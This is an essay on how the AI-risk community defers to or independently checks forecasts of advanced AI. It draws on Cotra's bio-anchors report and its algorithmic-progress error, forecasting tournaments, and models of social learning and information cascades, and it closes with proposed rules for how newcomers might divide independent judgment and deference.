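Cotra's prominence owed much to *Draft report on AI timelines*, which she posted in September 2020. As she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview, Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made this precise by requiring that the economy double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The forecast had four steps:

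1. Guess how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra weighted several "biological anchors", such as the computing capacity of the human brain.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly computation gets cheaper and how much more money companies will spend on it.
4. Find the year in which the largest affordable training run meets the requirement.

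The median date in Cotra's draft was about 2050. Later posts that link to the draft include one on research questions and one comparing AI charities. Such links show how often people started from Cotra's work, though a writer can link to the draft without adopting its date.

Some of them reached very different answers. Kokotajlo recalls replacing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones that seemed more plausible and getting a median of roughly 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could produce either date, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and chose numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed the intuition. Either way, two of the survey's most popular sources used the same framework and disagreed by 20 years. A newcomer who averaged their dates would still have depended on that framework being sound.

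Borrowed forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive do the most harm when funding depends on them. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had based its funding on a median of 30 years or more and a low probability of disaster, and asked for evidence to the contrary. One person with some inside knowledge agreed that the organisation's view around 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But this person didn't think those beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders mostly want to act on scenarios where AI comes soon and is dangerous, in which they can do more good. Another person, who had overseen the organisation's AI work, described spending a lot of time on what it should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

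These are people's memories of decisions they made or watched, and Yudkowsky was not fully persuaded. If the memories are accurate, the funder believed one date but also prepared for others, which limited the damage a wrong date could do. A newcomer who heard only "2050" might have planned a 30-year career.

The first of these people also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. That person declined to answer, so that researchers who depended on the funder wouldn't adopt its opinions. In this account, some communities still deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, and others deferred just as heavily to Yudkowsky. Both groups deferred more because of a reputation for good thinking than because of money, and both tended to underestimate how much they deferred.

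### Where the estimate went wrong

By 2026, people could compare Cotra's inputs with several years of data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, an assessment on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with predicting that more computation would keep improving AI, and with coming close on prices and spending. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that the effective computation for training AI would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

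The model required about a trillion-fold increase, which would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm estimate alone accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between the two growth rates. In 2025, John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

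Cotra based the 30% mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, not on another forecaster's estimate. The study found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't aim at it as directly as they can at a narrow test. Later research found that the apparent rate of improvement can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and advanced AI turned out to behave like a hard one. Even without her downward adjustment, Cotra's figure would have been far too low.

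She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and pointed out that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed, and called the model overconfident because it treated uncertain quantities as fixed numbers. A newcomer who read these critics, instead of borrowing only the date, would have known to watch the estimate of algorithmic progress.

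Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* complains that readers still find a 169-page report with graphs more impressive than Yudkowsky's criticism, which was written as a dialogue. This is a danger for newcomers, who may judge an argument by its length when they can't judge its content. But the detail in Cotra's report also allowed other people to find the number that turned out to be wrong.

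It is too early to say that the date itself was wrong, since the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 still gave a median of 2050 for their own definition of AGI. One reply to Yudkowsky compared his forecast with Cotra's. Yudkowsky had rarely given a date, but he had made a not very serious bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and had later hinted at something similar. The commenter took this to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 and thought 2037 would be the dividing line between that forecast and Cotra's. The commenter gave a 55% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would exist by then, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. Yudkowsky answered that people can do better by admitting they don't know than by making a lot of false statements.

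### Other forecasters were too slow as well

If Cotra's followers had been the only people to underestimate AI, their deference would be the obvious explanation. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 shows that the mistake was far more common. It gathered 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Three years later, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, which the organisers scored in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. On AI, they compared the results with the probabilities that each group had given them:

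| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four questions were unrelated, the experts' numbers would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four results, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 30,000. But faster progress in language models caused all four results, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The participants were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate every technology.

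Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far more accurate than members of the public. That supports the writer who would give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight, but only for AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

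In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither mostly optimists nor mostly pessimists. Their scores are therefore little help to a newcomer deciding whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

Forecasters have since had plenty of chances to correct themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of superforecasters, the public, and experts including computer scientists and economists. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was then an hour and a half.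 For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left, so the groups' close agreement was not a sign that their forecasts were accurate.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had the same trouble with a similar measure. In January 2026 her median forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February a new model scored about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, while its predecessor had scored five. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, she was rescoring other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's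 *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

People who expected faster AI progress predicted it more accurately. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that their six-month predictions would have done well if read as six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which looked extreme when it came out, described progress only a little faster than what followed. However, Todd and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy, so people who accurately predict what AI can do may not accurately predict its effects.

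### The spread of expert opinion

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still span decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, the discussion in 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the later dates came mostly from people who expected today's methods to fail. But assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 2050, with a 25% chance of a date after 2065. A newcomer who assumed the blog's range covered the whole debate could mistake a typical expert's forecast for a fringe view.

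Some people have also changed their forecasts a lot. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the person who had overseen Open Philanthropy's AI work recalled that in late 2021 they gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. They have since raised their estimate to more than 50% by about 2031.

Estimates of the danger differ even more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts its expert panel's estimates with one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The panel thought a catastrophe involving AI far less likely, giving it a 2% chance by 2050 and only 0.3% by 2030.

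Some published numbers also measure something other than opinion about AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. If every expert were certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of panellists to exaggerate and choose "rapid", the average answer would still be 23%. Newcomers who quoted the figure as a probability may therefore have adopted a belief the experts didn't hold.

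### Healthy disagreement or a few camps

As Dellsén's example of a community with two leaders showed, wide disagreement can come from very few independent opinions. Suppose 90 people belong to three equal camps, and each follower adopts her leader's date with a small independent error added. The leaders' errors are independent and have a variance of 1, and the followers' added errors have a variance of 0.25. The 90 dates will vary about three-quarters as much as 90 fully independent ones with the same individual accuracy, so the community will appear to disagree widely. But the average of the dates will be only as accurate as that of about four independent people. If the leaders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will be no more accurate than that of two.

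One sign that people have split into camps is that their views on a question cluster far apart and don't move when they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, the gap doesn't show that opinion in general splits into two groups, but it does show that a newcomer learns little from hearing that "experts" are or aren't worried without knowing which experts.

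Another sign of concentration is that prominent forecasters move their dates together. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The two forecasters work on the same model and the same evidence, so their moves don't give a newcomer two separate reasons to expect AI sooner. By August, the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, two well-known forecasters had each moved their dates later by about two years.

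The leading forecasters also read one another's drafts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. This is evidence that the circle is small, but not that its members conform. The article gives Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true, and people in the circle continue to publish forecasts that differ by years. Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed in public about the numbers in her model, and she later moved towards his conclusion. Disagreement that remains after people exchange reasons is more informative than disagreement between strangers who have never heard the other side.

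Disagreement helps only if people voice it, though. Someone who attended a private talk in 2018 recalled that two advisers close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that saying so would attract others to AI without making them worry about the risk. Newcomers therefore couldn't learn of their opinion. In the exchange about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky also mentioned that he had disliked the title *AI 2027*, which seemed to trade the authors' long-term credibility for attention. He hadn't objected because it seemed pointless, but one of the authors replied that they had wanted feedback and would probably have chosen another title.

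On this evidence, a few leading figures disagree for their own reasons, within a circle whose members share data and often models. That is more diversity than the survey's critics feared, but much less than the number of people quoting dates would suggest. Nobody has measured how closely the thousands of people outside the circle follow its views. A new survey could measure this by asking people for their independent impression, their overall view and the name of anyone they relied on.

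### Errors that people copied and errors that they made separately

The available comparisons suggest that people would have underestimated AI progress by more if they had relied on themselves. So although the shared underestimate looks like the outcome that critics of deference warn about, the comparisons don't support blaming it on deference. Superforecasters and the general public had less reason than AI safety researchers to follow Cotra or Kokotajlo, and they underestimated AI progress by more. A newcomer in 2021 who kept her initial expectations instead of following the field's leaders would probably have been further from the truth than one who adopted Cotra's forecast of 2050.

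People can also err in the same direction without copying each other. Todd had misjudged whether the recent speed-up would last, and had also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. Anyone looking at the same graphs could make these mistakes alone, so asking people to think separately would not have prevented them, just as it would not help jurors who have all seen the same misleading evidence.

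Copying did spread more specific errors. Someone who took the 2050 date from Cotra's report was also relying on its 30% figure for algorithms, even if she had never seen it. Davidson's update corrected one omission by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research, but it still assumed about the same growth in effective computation. The 23% figure for "rapid" progress is a purer case, because people who repeated it spread a misunderstanding that didn't come from evidence about AI.

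Sometimes the two kinds of error combine. When Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she said she hadn't followed individual AI capabilities closely and would probably have deferred to superforecasters about how soon particular achievements would come. The superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, so people who thought they were relying on Cotra's judgment alone could have adopted the superforecasters' error too.

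She also said that admitting a big change of mind might make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise her views too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and AI researchers would have said the opposite. Later evidence supported the direction her friends were pushing her in, but they would have pushed just as hard if they had been wrong. By early 2026 some of the pressure was in the other direction. After she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within the year, several forecasters, including some who usually expected faster progress than she did, told her that this seemed a bit high.

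A newcomer can correct a copied error by asking where a number came from and what it measures. An error that everyone made separately is harder to fix. Moving every borrowed date earlier isn't a reliable fix, because forecasters don't always underestimate the pace of progress. In her predictions for 2025, which she scored on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about AI's test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Shifting all the forecasts in one direction to correct either error would have made the other worse.

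## How many members should judge for themselves, and which

When everyone in a field makes the same mistake separately, somebody is more likely to notice it if one of them knows something the others don't. A newcomer may have such knowledge, or may only make the field's estimates noisier. In the earlier example, averaging Leila's date equally with one expert's raised the error variance from 1 to 1.25, but giving hers a fifth of the weight lowered it to 0.8. Her judgment helps others only if they know roughly how much to trust it.

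### What one more newcomer adds

Many surveys count everyone equally. Suppose a survey averages the dates of m experts, and the average has an error variance of A. Adding a newcomer whose variance is v, and whose errors are unrelated to the experts', improves the average only if:

v < (2m + 1)A

If the experts each have a variance of 1 and make independent errors, the limit is 3 for one expert and 2.1 for ten. Leila's variance is 4, so she makes the average worse in both cases.

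Leila helps more when the experts' errors are correlated. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.55, and the limit rises to about 11.6. Adding Leila then lowers the variance to 0.49, while adding a similar eleventh expert lowers it only to about 0.545. A field whose experts all use the same data and models can therefore gain more from a less skilled person with independent errors than from another expert. But if Leila learned the subject from those experts and her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs, including her raises the variance to 0.65. She improves the average only if that correlation is below about 0.19.

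Each additional newcomer improves the average forecast by less than the one before. If newcomers' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the average of ten newcomers' forecasts has a variance of 0.76, the average of 40 has 0.49 and the average of 1,000 has 0.40. A few dozen newcomers are therefore enough to give a field an independent forecast, and the rest can defer.

Looking for flaws in an argument takes more people. Suppose an expert's argument contains a flaw that any one newcomer has a 2% chance of noticing. If ten newcomers check it separately, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. But if each of the 100 also raises one mistaken objection, somebody has to work through 100 bad objections to find one or two good ones. Checking is therefore most useful where experts can quickly tell whether an objection is right.

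### What outsiders find and what they miss

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied people who solved problems in fields other than their own. InnoCentive had published 166 scientific problems from the laboratories of 26 firms and offered prizes averaging about $30,000. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of the problems, some for years. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166 problems.

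Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far each problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%. In one well-known case, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve what a firm had thought was a chemistry problem. Women were also more likely than men to win. The researchers suggest that exclusion from the centre of their professions gave women different approaches. But women may also submit only when they are surer of their answers, and the survey included only seven women who had won.

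These outsiders knew a great deal about some subject. About 65% of those surveyed had a doctorate, and respondents had finished their education an average of 16 years earlier. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had wholly or partly adapted an existing solution. The firms had also stated in advance what would count as a solution, and their scientists judged the entries without knowing who had submitted them. Since insiders had already failed to solve most of the problems, the results don't show that outsiders would do better on ordinary ones.

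For AI risk, this evidence favours a chip designer or a historian of technology over a student who knows only the standard reading list. It also suggests that a field should publish precise descriptions of its unsolved problems, so that people with relevant knowledge can recognise them. Few questions about loss of control have such clear criteria for success, but some technical ones do, like how to detect a model that is hiding what it can do.

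Studies of scientific papers come closer to testing newcomers themselves. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) analysed more than 29 million articles and counted how many of each article's authors had never published before. Teams with a larger share of beginners tended to write more "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the earlier work those papers built on. The pattern appeared in all 19 disciplines and in every decade from the 1940s on. Teams with a larger share of senior authors tended to write less disruptive papers.

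The correlation with the share of beginners was only 0.11, so that share accounts for about 1% of the variation between papers. Part of the correlation may come from how the score works. Beginner-heavy teams cited less popular work, and later authors are less likely to cite obscure references whatever the new paper contributes. But beginner-heavy teams also drew on more unusual combinations of journals, which doesn't depend on what later authors do. Their papers received fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive ones were often highly cited.

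In physics, teams whose members had never worked together before also wrote more disruptive papers, especially if the teams were large. The share of new members predicted disruptiveness better than the share of new partnerships did. But the unusual idea may come first and lead someone to look for new colleagues. *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025), however, describes evidence that teams become more successful as they learn to work together, particularly when their members differ in background or experience. Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Team formation and team impact* that it was unclear how many new members are best.

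The time it takes to learn a subject limits what beginners can do. Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major advances about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. One explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. AI safety is a young field, so a newcomer can probably learn what is known about a narrow topic sooner than in physics. A broad forecast is harder because it requires knowledge of computing, economics, politics and the behaviour of AI systems.

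### Why too many people copy

If checking takes effort and copying doesn't, a field will tend to have too few people who check. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed why in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), using a model of an imaginary species called the snerdwump. Each snerdwump must choose one of two behaviours, and the right one depends on the environment. Some check the environment for themselves, which takes effort. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, whose behaviour may be out of date.

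When copiers are rare, they do very well, because nearly everyone they copy has recently checked. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. Natural selection increases their number until they do no better than those who check. Their share of the population is then:

p = 1 − (1 − c)u / [(1 − u)(c − s)]

Here u is the chance that something disturbs the environment in a generation, after which its two states are equally likely. Checking carries a penalty of c and copying a penalty of s, both measured as fractions of the benefit of being right.

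Suppose the right behaviour gains 1 point, the wrong one loses 1, checking uses up 0.4 points, copying uses up none, and u is 10%. The formula then gives a share of about 83% copiers. Those who check are always right and end up with 0.6 points after the deduction for checking. Copiers are right 80% of the time, so they also average 0.6. The whole population therefore averages 0.6, the same as if nobody copied, because the copiers' mistakes cancel out the effort they save.

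The population would do better with fewer copiers. In this example, the average is highest, at 0.71, when about 56% copy and 44% check. But copiers then get 0.8 and checkers get 0.6, so any checker could get a third more by copying. A group therefore has to reward checkers to keep enough of them, as in Rich and Liu's urn puzzle.

Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, tested the idea with 300 Japanese students, who guessed 60 times which of two nests a rabbit was in. The rabbit moved in 20% of rounds. Each correct guess earned 30 yen, and some students could pay 15 yen for an imperfect clue. Students who could also see three other people's previous guesses bought fewer clues than those who worked alone.

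The students who could copy earned more, contrary to Rogers's result, probably because they could switch between copying and checking as they liked. But they guessed no more accurately. Copying likewise saves a newcomer time that she can spend on something else, but it doesn't help a field that needs accurate answers. When clues were free, there was weak evidence that seeing other people's guesses improved accuracy, which suggests that paying for newcomers' time to check things could help more than discouraging them from copying.

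Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a way out of Rogers's result in *Critical social learning*. A *critical social learner* copies first and checks only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. This strategy always beats pure copying. It usually beats checking everything too, but can lose that advantage if the environment changes very fast or people copy very inaccurately. In a simulation in *Rogers paradox a solution*, a few critical learners arise by mutation in a population of checkers. They take over almost completely, and the average result rises above what checkers alone achieve.

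With the numbers used above, a population of critical learners would average 0.98, because the environment switches to the other state in only 5% of generations and they rarely need to check. This assumes that they always recognise a mistake. In the version set out in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009), such learners can tell that a behaviour doesn't fit the environment without knowing which one would. If they noticed only one mistake in 20, their average would fall to about 0.34, well below the 0.6 they could get if they all checked.

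Newcomers can therefore safely start by copying others on questions that will soon be answered. If Leila copies a forecast of next year's test scores, she will find out within a year whether to trust its source. But she is unlikely to see anything that reveals a mistake in a copied estimate of the probability of human extinction.

Copying within small circles may do more harm. Rendell and colleagues found that when individuals copied only their neighbours, copying could spread even where it lowered the group's average result below what checkers would get. *Revisiting Rogers’ Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends Rogers’ model to people and AI systems that learn from one another. An AI model that learned about AI risk from the field's writing is also a copier, so a newcomer who asks it for a second opinion may get back the mistake they wanted to check for.

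### Who should go first

In Rogers's model nobody decides who checks. The economist Daniel Sgroi considered what happens if a planner makes an initial group, the "guinea pigs", choose before seeing anyone else's choice. The earlier cascade example shows how large this group should be. Each newcomer's private reading of a research programme is right 70% of the time, and a cascade settles on the truth about 75% of the time. Suppose instead that some newcomers first judge the programme separately, and everyone else adopts the majority answer of that group.

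| Newcomers who judge first | Chance that their majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 19 | 97% |
| 43 | 99.7% |

With 100 newcomers, the most people reach the right answer if 19 judge first. With 1,000 newcomers, the best number is only about 43, because having hundreds more judge first would make the majority only slightly more reliable, and those people couldn't rely on it themselves. If each reading is right only 60% of the time, the best number out of 100 rises to 31. So the number who should judge for themselves grows much more slowly than the field, and more should do so when each is less reliable.

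These figures depend on the 19 having independent evidence, which 19 graduates of the same course wouldn't have. They also apply to a single question, so a field with 50 open questions would need 50 such groups, although one person could belong to several.

The economists Lones Smith, Peter Norman Sørensen and Jianrong Tian concluded that if people still chose one at a time, a planner should let them follow the crowd eventually, but less readily than they would by themselves. Under a technical condition on the evidence, when the popular option looks better to someone, she should lean somewhat against it so that her choice reveals more to those who come later.

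The 70% example shows why the number of members who judge for themselves should be limited. A newcomer whose own reading is 70% reliable loses no accuracy by reporting it when the evidence so far makes an answer 70% likely. She gives up 14 percentage points when the evidence makes the answer 84% likely, and 23 at 93%. As the evidence grows stronger, one more reading also becomes less likely to change anyone's mind. Dissent therefore loses the least accuracy early on, before a field is sure of anything, which is an argument for encouraging it in a young field like AI safety. If AI changes in a way that makes the old evidence less relevant, dissent becomes worthwhile again.

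Smith, Sørensen and Tian's planner can get people to act this way by rewarding each person when the next one copies her choice, which gives her a stake in what the next person learns. Similarly, in the model in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, diversity can sustain itself if people prefer to listen to original opinions and everyone benefits from being listened to. In a real field, though, people may get attention for being loud or entertaining. A reward for being copied would be safer if it came several years later, once there was some evidence about who had been right.

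Some people will dissent without any reward. The economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued that a few overconfident people can be good for a group, because they act on their own information when everyone else is copying others. Overconfident people fail more often, so the best number to have depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are and how good their information is.

Suppose a cascade has begun and 20 of the newcomers who arrive later trust only their own readings. About six of them will disagree with the crowd if it is right, and about 14 will if it is wrong, so the number who disagree is good evidence of whether the crowd is right. But people can use this evidence only if they know who the 20 are and treat each as one person with an ordinary reading. If others mistake their confidence for expertise and copy them, a new cascade replaces the old one. If others dismiss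 them as cranks, the 20 lose accuracy themselves without informing anyone else.

### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation is about choosing research approaches rather than answering one question. It represents the possible approaches to a topic as a landscape in which height stands for scientific importance. Scientists start in unpromising places and can see only the approaches next to their own. Followers prefer neighbouring approaches that somebody has already tried, while mavericks avoid them. Followers alone often get stuck, but adding a few mavericks gets them moving towards the hills and makes them more productive.

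The model supports a mixture less strongly than it seems to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma pointed out that it implies *everyone* should be a maverick, because mavericks do better than followers. A mixture makes sense only if being a maverick has some further drawback that the simulation leaves out. Thoma attributed this result to implausible assumptions and built another model in which scientists can see and move further. A mixture does help in that model, as long as scientists know enough about one another's work and can change topics easily enough.

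The philosophers Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson went further. They traced Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions to errors and argued that deliberately avoiding what others have tried need not be the best way to search. An approach that somebody has tried with some success is a good place to start looking if good approaches lie close together on the landscape, but if they are scattered, it gives little indication of where the next one is.

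Nobody knows what the landscape of AI safety research looks like, so these models can't determine what percentage of researchers should be mavericks. Thoma's conditions still help decide who should be one. A newcomer who can't yet tell what others have tried will often repeat it by accident, and one who has spent all her savings on a project can't easily change topics.

### Four rules for AI risk

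A field could divide deference and independent judgment in at least four ways:

- Newcomers defer, while senior people try to think differently from one another.
- Some newcomers explore, and the others defer.
- Everyone judges a few questions and defers on the rest.
- Everyone judges a question before looking at the experts' answers.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the effective altruism community already comes fairly close to having juniors defer and seniors diverge. People gain from deferring while they have little status and from being original once they have a lot. Opinions then mostly pass from senior to junior people, so senior people seldom hear their own opinions repeated and mistake them for independent support. This arrangement suits a subject that takes years to learn, and it puts most of the risk of pursuing odd ideas on people with secure jobs.

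Newcomers become less accurate if they copy one senior person who is trying to be different. They would do better to believe something close to the seniors' average while working on one senior person's project. The rule fails if the seniors don't really differ, and the best-known forecasters of AGI share much of their data and often their models. It also fails over time if the field promotes people for agreeing with prevailing views. After ten years of deferring, the next generation of seniors would have had little practice at judging for themselves. Kamal and Baten found that senior-heavy teams write less disruptive papers, which is another reason not to rely on seniority for originality.

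Asking some newcomers to explore lets the field learn from them before they absorb its assumptions, much as March's organisation learned from recruits. But the explorers bear nearly all the risk. Even on InnoCentive, where the problems were clear and most entrants were highly qualified, only 59 of the 993 people who submitted solutions won anything. Most explorers in AI risk would likewise have little to show an employer. A funder could take on some of this risk by paying explorers for a fixed period and helping them find ordinary jobs afterwards.

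Explorers, like March's recruits, add little if they already agree with the field. Choosing them by lot from qualified applicants in different fields would make such agreement less likely. The plan would still fail if the explorers all chose the same unfashionable idea, or if nobody could tell a good result from a bad one.

If everyone judges a few questions, they share the work. A newcomer might spend a month on one part of a forecast and accept other people's answers to the rest. An extension of Rogers's model supports this approach. In that version, copying does raise the average result when the environment is complex and learners have limited attention, because learners can specialise in what they check. Judging a few questions also gives every newcomer some practice.

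The weakness of letting newcomers choose which questions to judge is that they may all pick the same ones. Suppose 100 newcomers each judge two of a field's 50 open questions. If they choose at random, only about one question gets no attention. If four-fifths of their choices go to the ten most popular questions, about 15 of the other 40 get none. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of which questions people have checked. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that people often assume others have examined a topic more carefully than anyone has, and the list could prevent this too.

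Newcomers should also pick questions on which experts have only a small advantage over them. Another forum member argued that deference makes more sense in established sciences than on philosophical questions or predictions about the distant future, where a bright student may do nearly as well as an expert. Another good choice is a number that many conclusions depend on, such as Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. Anyone who had spent a month on it might have changed the dates that many people had taken from her forecast. But specialists can each approve their own part of an argument while nobody checks whether the parts fit together. If the whole framework is wrong, as Yudkowsky thought Cotra's was, checking its inputs one by one won't reveal that.

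The last arrangement, in which everyone judges first and then looks, has the best experimental support, since people who answer privately before seeing other answers preserve information that would otherwise be lost. It takes some of each newcomer's time but doesn't have to make her less accurate, because she can defer as much as she likes afterwards. Unlike copying first and checking later, it doesn't depend on noticing when a copied belief is wrong, so it is better suited to questions about catastrophe, which may never have a clear answer.

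This rule works only if newcomers know enough to make a judgment. A date from someone who has never thought about AI is close to a random number, while someone who has been in the field for six months has usually heard the experts' dates already. The best time to ask newcomers is therefore after they have learned the relevant facts but before they have learned the experts' conclusions. A reading course can arrange this for some questions by assigning the facts first. Someone must also record these first answers, or the field gains only more copies of the experts' forecasts. Like any way of keeping two views, this rule preserves different forecasts but not different research.
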